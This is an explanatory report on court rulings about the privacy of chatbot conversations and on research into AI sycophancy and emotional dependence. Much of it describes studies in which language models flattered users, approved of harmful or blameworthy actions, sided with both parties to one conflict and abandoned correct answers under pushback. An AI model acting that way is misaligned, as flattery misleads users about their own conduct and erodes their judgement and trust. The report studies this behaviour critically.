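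*United States v. Heppner*, decided in New York in February 2026, tested whether privilege could cover conversations with a chatbot. Bradley Heppner, a businessman charged with fraud, had hired lawyers after learning that prosecutors were investigating him. On his own initiative, he used Claude to prepare reports on how he might defend himself. Federal agents later seized about 31 of these documents. His lawyers argued that he had typed in things they had told him, had written the reports to get their advice and had then shared the results with them.

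Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that the prosecutors could have the documents. Claude is not a lawyer, so these were not communications between a lawyer and a client. He also found that they weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect conversations, train on them and disclose them to others, including government authorities. Heppner had not gone to Claude at his lawyers' request, and giving the documents to his lawyers afterwards could not make them privileged.

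A separate rule, the work-product doctrine, protects material that people prepare for a lawsuit. Rakoff held that it didn't apply either, because the lawyers had neither written the reports nor asked for them. He suggested that the result might have been different if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, since Claude might then have functioned somewhat like their assistant.

The point about confidentiality is the most open to challenge. Email companies also store messages and may have to disclose them to the authorities, yet people don't normally lose privilege by emailing their lawyer. But Heppner would probably have lost even if Anthropic had promised complete secrecy, because he wasn't talking to a lawyer.

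A federal court in Michigan reached a different result the same month, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. A woman who was suing her former employer without a lawyer had used ChatGPT to prepare her case, and the employer demanded the records. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused to order her to hand them over, treating them as protected work product. He described chatbots as "tools, not persons" and reasoned that she had not given up that protection by using ChatGPT, because a person loses it by revealing material to an opponent or in a way likely to reach one.

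The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Michigan woman was acting as her own lawyer in a civil case, where the rules expressly protect material that a party prepares. Heppner had lawyers who played no part in what he wrote. But Rakoff treated typing something into a chatbot as telling a third party, while Patti treated it more like using a word processor. Neither ruling would help Ruth, who wasn't preparing for a lawsuit when she described her marriage. If she and her husband divorced, his lawyers could ask her to produce the conversation, and she would probably have to if the judge found it relevant.

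### Chats as evidence

In August 2026, the Washington Post counted at least 12 court cases that used people's chat histories. That is a small number compared with the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots, though a newspaper's count will miss cases that attracted no attention. In one well-known example, from October 2025, federal prosecutors charged a man with starting a fire that became the deadly Palisades fire in Los Angeles. They cited a question he had asked ChatGPT about whether someone is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire.

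Chatbot records can be misleading evidence. People use chatbots to write fiction, rehearse arguments and ask about things that frighten them, so a question about a crime doesn't prove that someone intended to commit one. But the records can also reveal more than a search history. Christakis points out that a search for "headache nausea" reveals a topic, while a chatbot user might add how frightened they are, what they can afford and whom they haven't told.

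A lawsuit can also affect the privacy of people who aren't part of it. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for using their articles without permission, and wanted ChatGPT's records to see how often it reproduced their work. In May 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have erased, including ones users had deleted. The order did not cover ChatGPT's enterprise accounts. OpenAI had to keep consumers' newly deleted chats until that September, and it had to hold on to some of the saved ones after that.

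The court then ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations after removing identifying details. OpenAI objected that almost all of them had nothing to do with the case. OpenAI, which has a lot to lose in the dispute, says that the Times first asked for 1.4 billion conversations. It also says that it offered to search the sample for chats that might contain Times articles and to provide general data on how people had used ChatGPT, but that the Times rejected both offers.

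The publishers also had a reasonable case. OpenAI could influence what they found if it chose which conversations to search for, and chats that didn't reproduce articles might matter to its defence. In January 2026, a second judge upheld the order, relying on the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting who could see the records. OpenAI acknowledged that the Times could not make the data public outside the court process. These are real safeguards, although removing identifying details has the same limits here as in OpenAI's filter for its contractors.

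### When other people have a reason to look

A rule that nobody could ever open a conversation would protect Ruth's confidences, but it would also prevent a defendant from using a chat to prove their innocence, or a family from finding out what a chatbot said to someone who died. In 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI, and their son's conversations with ChatGPT were central to their case. Without the records, they would have had little chance of showing how ChatGPT had answered him.

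Safety teams face a harder decision, because they may see a conversation before anyone has come to harm. In August 2025, OpenAI said that when users seemed to be planning to hurt others, it sent their conversations to human reviewers, who could refer an imminent threat to the police. It said it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police at the time, out of respect for users' privacy. Calling the police more readily would catch more real threats, but it would also send officers to people who were venting, writing stories or describing thoughts they would never act on, and some of them might then stop confiding in anyone.

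A high threshold for telling the police can leave a dangerous user unreported. In June 2025, OpenAI banned an 18-year-old's ChatGPT account after its systems flagged conversations about violence. Staff discussed whether to tell the police, but the company decided the conversations didn't show a credible and imminent plan. In February 2026, the user killed eight people, most of them at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack and later said it would refer such cases more readily.

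Nobody can know whether an earlier call would have prevented the killings, and the company's staff had to judge one alarming account among many without knowing what would follow. But the case weakens the argument that privacy requires a provider to do nothing with what it sees. Doctors and therapists also sometimes have to break a confidence to protect someone, but they work under professional rules about when to do so, while chatbot providers largely write their own.

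A dispute later arose over whether to seal the attacker's logs, which would keep them from the public. The bereaved families have a strong reason to want to know what OpenAI saw, and the public has an interest in judging whether the company acted reasonably. But publication could expose other people whom the attacker mentioned, or give a future attacker ideas. A court can sometimes meet both concerns by letting the families and their lawyers read the full record while releasing only parts of it to the public.

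## Does agreement make people trust a chatbot more?

When Ruth asked a chatbot whether it was so bad to read her husband's messages in secret, it told her she was only protecting herself. That answer might make her trust the chatbot more, because it seems to understand her, or less, if she suspects it would have approved of anything. Researchers have found both reactions. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of increased trust.

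### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues began by measuring how often 11 language models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, approved of what a user had done or planned to do. They used three collections of text:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice, which Reddit users or professional columnists had also answered.
- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the top comment said yes.
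- 6,560 statements in which people mentioned doing something potentially harmful, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto their work.

For the advice requests and harmful actions, the researchers excluded replies that were neutral or that only implied approval, then calculated the share of remaining replies that approved.

The paper's best-known figure, that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, can make the difference look modest. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that among replies to advice requests that took a clear position, people approved in 39% and the models in about 87%. The models therefore approved more than twice as often, a difference of 48 percentage points. However, each model took a clear position in only 14% to 43% of its replies. As a share of all replies, most of the models still gave clear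 approval more often than people did, but two of the smaller ones did not.

The researchers had selected Reddit posts where the top comment blamed the user, and the models sided with the user in 51% of them. One user had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch in a park with no bins. The top comment said that visitors should take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable". Because of how the posts were selected, the human rate for comparison is 0%, so the result doesn't show how much more lenient the models are than people in general. The models approved of the harmful actions in 47% of the replies that took a position, ranging from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek.

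Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the human comparison in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng argued that top-rated comments and expert replies may not reflect how people treat one another in real life, where humans flatter too (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Ruth's sister, for example, might also have told her that she was only protecting herself. In their response to the letter, Cheng and colleagues accepted that no single human standard is perfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, a neutral outsider, an editor and an assistant. They had chosen judges with no stake in the conflict because people often see AI as neutral. They got similar results when paid online workers did the judging, but said that how people close to the user would compare is still an open question.

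A later test avoids the problem of choosing human judges. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, 1,591 conflicts, each told once from each side. In about a quarter of the conflicts, the model told both parties that they weren't in the wrong, even though it hadn't been instructed to be agreeable. Sometimes neither party is in the wrong, but a chatbot that sides with whoever is telling the story could tell both Ruth and her husband what they wanted to hear.

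### Approval and judgement in three experiments

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to find out how approval affects people. In the first two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had blamed for a conflict, though participants didn't know this. In one conflict, the person announces a pregnancy at a family Christmas, three weeks after a sister-in-law's miscarriage. Participants then read a reply that either said they had done nothing wrong or explained why they were in the wrong.

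The third experiment came closer to confiding, because each of 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own, such as hurting a sibling by not inviting them to a party, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as the opposite. Both had to stay polite and empathic. Participants then rated how right they had been and how far they agreed that they should apologise, try to make things better or change something about themselves.

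The table shows how people who received approval differed from those who received disapproval, in the first experiment and in the live chats.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the reply's quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |
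| Trust in the chatbot's performance | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Trust in its morals | 6% higher | 9% higher |
| Intention to use it again for similar questions | 13% higher | 13% higher |

In the second experiment, 801 people imagined being in a conflict. Approval raised their belief that they were right by 43% and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 21%. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

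Approval affected people's judgement of their own conflicts much less than their judgement of imagined ones, but it affected trust about equally in both cases. People know far more about their own quarrels than they could learn from a short description, which may make them harder to persuade, but they could still enjoy hearing that they were right.

One possible reason for the effect on judgement is that the approving chatbot said less about the other person. It raised that person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages. If Ruth's chatbot never asks how her husband would feel about her reading his messages, she may not think about it.

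### What kind of trust rose

Cheng and colleagues measured trust with an established questionnaire on which people rate a system from 0 to 7. Performance trust combines ratings of how dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous the system is. Moral trust combines ratings of how moral, truthful, considerate and genuine it is, and of its integrity and goodwill. Performance trust roughly matches what Mayer and colleagues call ability, while moral trust covers integrity and benevolence. In the live chats, approval raised each score by a little under half a point.

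None of these ratings was about keeping a secret, so the experiments measured trust in the chatbot, not the provider. The ratings also show what people thought of the chatbot after one conversation, which isn't the same as being willing to be vulnerable to it. The closest measure of reliance was the single question about using the chatbot again.

Warning people that a reply comes from an AI may not protect them from the effects of its approval. In the second experiment, everyone read AI-written replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. Those participants trusted the writer more, by about 1.1 points for moral trust and 0.6 for performance trust. However, telling participants that the reply came from an AI made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship, and it didn't significantly weaken the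 effect of approval on either.

One explanation is that people judge trustworthiness by who is speaking, while a reply can also persuade them through the reasons it gives and what it leaves out. Someone who thinks little of AI can still find the excuse it offers convincing, and may not notice that the reply ignored the sister-in-law. Most people also like to believe they were in the right, so they may need little persuading. Cheng and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and their experiment could have missed a small effect of the label. But *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title using the same questions about rightness and repair.

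Approval had a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as objective. This makes sense if people discount approval from anyone they expect to take their side. Ruth knows her sister is loyal, so her sister's approval is weak evidence that she was right. If she thinks a chatbot has no loyalties, its approval seems like stronger evidence. The machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are impartial, could therefore make a chatbot's agreement more persuasive. But participants rated the adviser's objectivity themselves, and some may have called a reply objective because it had convinced them.

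An agreeable reply can sound neutral. According to a Stanford news article (2026), the models rarely told users outright that they were right, and instead tended to use neutral, academic language. When one user admitted to deceiving a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, a model called this "unconventional" but suggested that it came from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. In their written comments, participants described the approving chatbot as objective or unbiased about as often as the disapproving one (7% and 8% of comments).

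### Did approval raise trust, or did disapproval lower it?

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so the difference in trust could have arisen because approval raised people's trust in the chatbot, disapproval lowered it, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limit and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

The live chats are also hard to interpret because the disapproving chatbot had instructions to find the user at fault whatever they said, even though the researchers deliberately chose conflicts in which reasonable people could take either side. Someone who kept a party small and then heard over eight rounds that this was morally unacceptable had good reason to doubt the chatbot, which may have been no more honest than the approving one. And since reasonable people could side with the user, we can't assume that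 participants who felt more in the right were mistaken.

The approving chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did in the same conversations, so the live chats compared something close to an ordinary chatbot with an unusually harsh one. The imagined conflicts are better evidence that people trust unwarranted approval, because in those, Reddit users had at least judged the person to be in the wrong.

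Naveed and Fain's experiment helps separate the two explanations. They had 200 people talk with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. One version was the ordinary model, and two were told to be more agreeable. The fourth, the "objective" version, was told to put accuracy first, disagree where appropriate and remain respectful. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 4.26 for the ordinary version and 3.73 for the objective one. The two more agreeable versions did not differ significantly from the ordinary one.

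This suggests that a chatbot loses more trust by disagreeing than it gains by becoming more agreeable, and that people can place more trust in a less reliable chatbot. On a separate set of factual questions, where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective version finished with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the most agreeable one.

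But the ordinary version wasn't neutral either. In one test, it chose the user's stated view 72% of the time, where 50% would mean no bias towards the user. Adding more flattery to a chatbot that already agrees so often may do little to increase trust. People also found the objective version less respectful, so its tone, rather than its disagreement, may have lowered their trust. A debate about the working week is also much less personal than a quarrel with a husband.

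In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, a friendly tone didn't change how much approval affected people's judgement. There was weak evidence that friendliness increased moral trust in the disapproving reply but not in the approving one. If that result holds up, people may accept criticism more readily from a chatbot that delivers it kindly.

All of these results come from short sessions with people in the United States. Nobody checked whether participants later apologised to the person they had hurt or went back to the chatbot. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) adds a neutral chatbot and follows people over time.

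### When people notice the flattery

Some earlier experiments found that agreement reduced trust. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month Napoleon died. Half used the standard version of ChatGPT and half used a version that agreed with whatever answer they gave. Participants had to consult the chatbot on the first question but could choose whether to use it for the other two. Across all three, the group with the standard version used it and followed its answer 94% of the time, compared with 58% for the group with the agreeable version.

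Carro admits that the agreement was "highly exaggerated". She also excluded participants if their agreeable chatbot gave accurate answers, so the result applies only to a chatbot that agreed all the time. Many participants realised its behaviour was abnormal and blamed the instructions or the customised version.

Carro showed half of each group the correct answers. She concludes that people distrusted the agreeable chatbot whether or not they could check its answers. But when participants rated their trust before and after the task, it fell significantly only among those who had seen the correct answers. Her best evidence comes from 16 people who never saw the correct answers and kept using the agreeable chatbot throughout. Fifteen of them said its answers were not reliable or accurate, and 12 said this was because it agreed with them. They had followed it without trusting it, which was easy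 because it only confirmed what they already thought.

A chatbot can agree without flattering, and the combination may be what makes people suspicious. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. Two praised the user and two kept a neutral tone. Within each pair, one shifted to the user's opinion after a balanced opening, while the other went on giving both sides. People rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale:

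| | Moved to the user's opinion | Kept giving both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Praised the user | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Changing its opinion to match the user's made the chatbot seem less authentic if it also praised the user, but more authentic if its tone was neutral. People who found the chatbot more authentic also tended to trust it more. Praise also made people feel more as if they were dealing with someone, which went with higher trust too, so it wasn't harmful in itself.

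These differences are modest, and participants barely noticed the praise, rating the two flattering chatbots 4.97 for how complimentary they were and the two neutral ones 4.81. The link with trust is also partly correlational, because the researchers controlled what the chatbot said but not how authentic people found it. Even so, the experiment suggests why the approving chatbot in the live chats kept people's trust. It had instructions to be polite and empathic, but none to flatter them.

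A later study found a similar difference between agreeing and fawning. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire called *The Social Sycophancy Scale* by having people read conversations between a chatbot and another user and rate the chatbot. The ratings fell into three groups. The table gives correlations from two samples of about 290 people each. A correlation of 0 means no association, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

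| Aspect of sycophancy | Example of what people rated | Correlation with trust | Correlation with perceived empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | Supporting the user's viewpoint | −0.01 and 0.02 | 0.34 and 0.34 |
| Obsequiousness | Flattering the user excessively | −0.26 and −0.34 | 0.09 and −0.06 |
| Excitement | Being enthusiastic about the conversation | 0.24 and 0.25 | 0.45 and 0.45 |

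People trusted a chatbot less when it seemed to be currying favour and more when it seemed enthusiastic. Agreement made a chatbot seem more empathic but was not associated with trust. This differs from Cheng and colleagues' results. The lack of a neutral condition can't easily explain the difference, because the less sycophantic chatbots in these conversations also challenged the user.

A more likely reason is that the raters were reading someone else's conversation. A stranger who sees a chatbot excuse Ruth gets no comfort from the excuse and may find the flattery easier to spot. The correlations also don't show what caused what, since people who already distrust a chatbot may be quicker to call its compliments excessive.

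People may find sycophancy harder to recognise when they are using the chatbot themselves. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 novices worked on problems with a sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. Most couldn't tell that one was more sycophantic, and they rated both as highly helpful and reliable. Many of those who did notice a difference attributed it to how they had phrased their questions.

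Some users do notice the flattery, though, and many discuss it online. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT. Some people had become suspicious because the chatbot lavishly praised every question. Others tested it by proposing a bad business idea, pretending to be someone else or giving the same prompt to a competitor. One person complained that ChatGPT gave in whenever they objected, even when they were wrong, and said they could no longer trust its judgement. Another had believed in a project because ChatGPT praised it, and lost all motivation on realising that the praise meant little.

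Noshin and colleagues searched for words connected with flattery, so their sample can't show how many users notice it. Their estimate that about 1.3% of the discussions mentioned a loss of trust is rough because it relies on counting words.

### When agreement wins trust and when it loses it

Whether people notice the flattery seems to matter most. Sun and Wang's experiment varied only the chatbot's behaviour, not the topic. When the chatbot shifted to the user's opinion, it seemed sincere if its tone was neutral and insincere if it added praise. Carro's chatbot agreed so blatantly that many people recognised the flattery. The replies Cheng and colleagues studied often presented approval as a considered judgement, which gave people less reason to doubt it.

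Trust also depends on whether someone can check the answer, partly because a failed check reveals sycophancy. If Ruth's neurologist corrects something the chatbot agreed with about her disease, she may doubt its other answers too. She has no such check on its answer about her husband's messages. She could tell the story from his side to see whether the chatbot supports him too, but few people are likely to do this when upset.

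It also matters what the person wants from the conversation. Someone testing a business plan is worse off if the chatbot hides the plan's flaws. But in Noshin and colleagues' study, some people who were isolated or dealing with trauma valued ChatGPT's affirmation, and some said it had helped them recognise abuse. Not all of this affirmation was sycophancy, since a chatbot that tells someone they didn't deserve to be abused is right. The same person may want support while venting and honest advice later.

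We can't yet say how much each of these conditions contributes, because none of these experiments varied all three. In Carro's experiment, the chatbot's agreement was obvious and concerned facts, and people wanted the right answer. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, the approval was less obvious, the questions had no answer to look up, and people were discussing their own behaviour. These chats are much closer to confiding, so people who confide in a chatbot may be among those most likely to trust it because it agrees with them.

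### Does more trust lead to more disclosure?

None of these experiments measured whether people told the chatbot more about themselves afterwards. They measured trust, judgement and, in some cases, the intention to return. Sun and Wang asked people whether the chatbot would respond caringly if someone shared their concerns, which measures expectations rather than disclosure. Naveed and Fain counted messages and found no significant difference between the four versions, with an average of about 3.4 exchanges per discussion. Message counts are a poor measure of disclosure, since people can debate a ban on plastics at length without revealing anything private.

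People do not necessarily disclose more to chatbots they trust more. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, the two chatbots that obtained the most personal information were also the least trusted. Agreement might still increase disclosure by bringing people back. Cheng and colleagues' participants said approval would make them more likely to return, and in Akbulut and colleagues' five-day trial, people revealed more from day to day even to a chatbot that remembered nothing about them.

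Noticing the flattery could reduce trust. One Reddit user in Noshin and colleagues' study stopped talking to AI about personal matters after deciding its warmth was manipulative. Others kept using ChatGPT but skipped over the compliments, or told it to challenge them.

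## What happens when people keep confiding in an agreeable chatbot?

Ruth came back to her chatbot after three nights. If she keeps confiding in it for weeks, its agreement could affect more than her opinion of one quarrel. She might find her sister hard work by comparison, or feel that she can't cope without the chatbot. Most of the experiments on agreement described so far lasted a single session, so they can't show whether either happens.

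### Three weeks of agreement

The best evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, in which Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues report five studies with 3,075 American adults. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o, now an old model. One version had instructions to agree with users and support their views, while a neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides. GPT-4o tends to validate people even without being told to, so the researchers ran each neutral reply through the model again to remove affirming language.

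Two of the shorter studies show that an agreeable chatbot gives people more of the support they normally look for in friends and family, but not more informative advice. In one, 228 people rated what they would want from a conversation about a personal problem. They wanted much more understanding and encouragement from someone close to them than from an AI, but about the same amount of practical information from either. In the other, 391 people discussed a problem with one of the two chatbots. The agreeable one got higher ratings for understanding and encouragement, but not for information.

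In another study, 592 people named someone they would usually ask for advice, discussed their problem with a chatbot, and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who had used the agreeable chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to be understood, and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through. If Ruth feels that way, she may not ring her sister, who might have asked how her husband would feel. But the study measured only expectations and didn't track whether people later had the conversation.

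In the main three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 participants to the agreeable chatbot, the neutral one, a challenging one that questioned their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, choosing from 16 topics. In each topic, people were considering something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose these topics because careless approval could do the most harm there. The chatbots had no memory of earlier conversations.

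The table compares the agreeable chatbot with the neutral one. The last column gives the difference between them in units of standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary.

| Outcome | Agreeable chatbot compared with neutral | Size of difference |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for asking close friends and family, not the AI, for advice | 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale | 0.19 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 | 0.20 |
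| How much better understood people felt by other people than by the chatbot | 0.13 points against 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference | 0.03 |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference | 0.08 |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference | 0.01 |

These effects are too small for anyone in the trial to have noticed them in a friend. The difference in satisfaction is what we would see if about one person in five had answered one point lower. A randomly chosen person from the neutral chatbot group would be more satisfied than one from the other group about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Both groups were fairly satisfied with their social lives.

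People with the agreeable chatbot saw others just as much as before, but found it slightly less satisfying. They had come to feel almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, and this narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that effortless understanding may raise the standard by which people judge their friends. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't randomly assign how understood people felt, so something else could have caused both that feeling and the lower satisfaction.

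The researchers also tested an alternative explanation, that the agreeable chatbot turned people against whoever they had been complaining about. In a further study with 1,099 people, one conversation with it, compared with the neutral version, didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues had found that approval made people less willing to repair a relationship, but they compared approval with disapproval. The two results are compatible if much of the effect in the earlier experiments came from telling people they were wrong. Resentment might also take several conversations to build up.

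Comparing the agreeable chatbot with a neutral one avoids the main weakness of those earlier experiments. But the trial can't show whether people who confide in an agreeable chatbot end up less satisfied than people who don't confide in a chatbot at all, because the questions about satisfaction were in the weekly surveys, and people without a chatbot completed only the first and last surveys. The researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure rather than a main outcome, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

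People felt better after talking to the agreeable chatbot than after talking to the others, and they felt increasingly understood by it. But their general emotional well-being over the three weeks was no different. The effects were also no stronger among people with few social ties, the group many observers worry about most.

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that even small effects matter when hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. This is true if the effects last and apply outside the trial. But three weeks is too short to tell whether dissatisfaction grows, levels off or disappears as people get used to the chatbot. Paid participants who discuss set topics may also take a chatbot's sympathy less seriously than someone like Ruth, who turned to one because she was frightened.

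Many people would choose the agreeable version anyway. In the last study, 500 people had short conversations with an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the agreeable one, compared with about a third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity. Each conversation had only three exchanges, so people were choosing on first impressions.

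### Does confiding make people dependent?

Emotional dependence on a chatbot means feeling that one needs it and being distressed without it. Someone can use a chatbot every day without being dependent on it. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied dependence in a four-week trial run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or any topic they liked.

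People who trusted the chatbot more were also more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the study (a coefficient of 0.13). Fang and colleagues didn't randomise trust, and they measured it only at the end, so the result doesn't show that trust causes dependence. People who had come to need the chatbot may have decided that it was trustworthy, or people who attach easily may both trust it and depend on it more. The researchers present the result as a hypothesis for later studies to test.

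The researchers randomly assigned conversation topics, and the results don't fit the idea that confiding makes people dependent. Compared with people who could discuss anything, those given personal topics ended up lonelier (a coefficient of 0.03) but less dependent (−0.06), though both effects were tiny. Among people who talked for longer each day, neither effect was significant, and impersonal topics were associated with greater dependence.

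One reason for caution is that the personal topics were fairly gentle. In one prompt, the user asked the chatbot to help them reflect on what they were most grateful for, a much less sensitive subject than a failing marriage. Another is that the people who could discuss anything talked for longer, about 6 minutes a day compared with 5. The researchers adjusted for this, but the topic itself affected how long people talked, so the adjustment may have distorted the comparison.

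By contrast, people who typed revealed more about themselves than people who spoke, and were also more dependent at the end after adjustment for time. Their greater disclosure counts against the suspicion of some of Cao and colleagues' interviewees that people are less careful when speaking aloud. The results don't show that disclosure caused the dependence, because the voice chatbots also had different instructions and gave fewer empathetic replies.

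How people imagined the chatbot may also matter. Those who thought it shared their emotions were more dependent on it, while those who thought it recognised and responded to their troubles socialised more with other people. Both associations were weak, and Fang and colleagues again hadn't controlled what people believed. Cao and colleagues' interviewees drew a similar distinction between a chatbot that understands and one that resonates with their feelings.

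Participants who used the chatbot more tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less social, whatever they talked about. They chose how long to talk beyond the required minimum, so lonely people may have chosen to talk more. Every group used a chatbot, so we can't tell from the trial how any of them would have fared without one. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but so did socialising, and the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain both.

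Two other trials did include people who weren't asked to confide in a chatbot. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) followed 149 people for five weeks in the summer of 2024. The researchers asked 89 of them to spend at least ten minutes a day talking to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi about matters such as stress, health or relationships. The other 60 used AI as they normally did. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which makes Copilot.

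By the end, 36 of the 89 agreed that they felt attached to their chatbot, and attachment had risen significantly more in their group than in the comparison group. One participant, who felt that ChatGPT knew things about her that close friends did not, wrote, "I cried saying goodbye to them on Monday night." But scores for dependence, which covered symptoms such as withdrawal and loss of control, rose no more than in the comparison group. About 15% of people in each group had at least one such symptom. So people can become attached to a chatbot, at least over five weeks, without losing control of how much they use it.

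The same trial suggests that confiding makes further confiding easier. People who had discussed emotional matters with a chatbot reported a greater increase in comfort with discussing their health, stress and personal struggles with AI, but not with seeking companionship from it. They were also more likely to call AI a primary source of emotional support, although on average they still disagreed that it was one. And they disagreed less strongly that AI had made their mental health worse (1.57 against 1.22 for the others, where 1 means strongly disagree). The difference was small and both groups mostly reported no harm, but it is a reason not to conclude from the trial that confiding is harmless.

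In the Replika trial mentioned earlier, the comparison group played word games such as Wordle. After 21 days, Guingrich and Graziano found no significant difference in loneliness or social health between the 78 people who had chatted and the 77 who had played. The chatbot users reported wanting company and support more strongly after one and two weeks, but not after three. Those who saw more human qualities in Replika said it had improved their relationships, although their scores on a separate measure of social health didn't support this.

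*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. This makes it hard to call companion chatbots addictive for people in general. But the participants had not sought out a companion, and the researchers asked them to avoid telling it anything sensitive, so the trial is better evidence about chatting with Replika than about confiding in it. With fewer than 80 people in each group, it could also have missed effects as small as those Ibrahim and colleagues found.

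People who choose to keep an AI companion may fare differently from people assigned one by a researcher. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship predicted less interaction with other people and, through that, lower well-being. Part of this association could run the other way, since someone whose friendships are fading has more reason to talk to a companion. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes earlier research suggesting that people turned to AI companions because they were lonely, and that continued use could then isolate them further.

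### Signs of overreliance in real conversations

Trials average results over many people, which can hide a few who become very dependent. *From Reliance to Overreliance* looks for such people in 114 chat histories that 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika donated to researchers. The researchers left out histories that consisted only of storytelling. They listed 14 signs of emotional overreliance and, separately, 35 kinds of harm. Three to five people read each history. The researchers counted a harm only if the conversation linked it to the chatbot, so a user's misery at work, for example, did not count by itself.

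They found at least one sign of overreliance in 63.2% of the histories and evidence of harm in 10.5%. The first figure sounds alarming, but the list of signs is broad. The two most common were treating the chatbot as a real companion and telling it about one's private life, so Ruth would have qualified on her first evening. The more worrying signs were much rarer:

| Sign | Histories containing it, out of 114 |
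|---|---|
| Treating the chatbot as a real companion | 58 |
| Sharing private life | 35 |
| Depending on it for comfort | 16 |
| Letting it decide emotional questions, such as whether a reaction was justified | 13 |
| Saying that only the chatbot meets one's needs | 5 |
| Feeling no need to talk to other people | 5 |
| Returning compulsively | 1 |

The signs were also concentrated in a few people, with five histories containing about 61% of the messages that showed any sign. One user told their companion that it no longer seemed to care whether they came around. Studying a typical user therefore reveals little about the people most at risk, which is one reason an average effect close to zero doesn't prove that a chatbot is safe for everyone.

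The 10.5% doesn't measure the share of companion users whom chatbots harm. People with the most painful chat histories may have kept them back, as with other collections of shared chats, and a history won't show that a user has stopped seeing friends unless they mention it. The recorded harms ranged from mild, such as annoyance with the chatbot, to serious, including one that involved a divorce.

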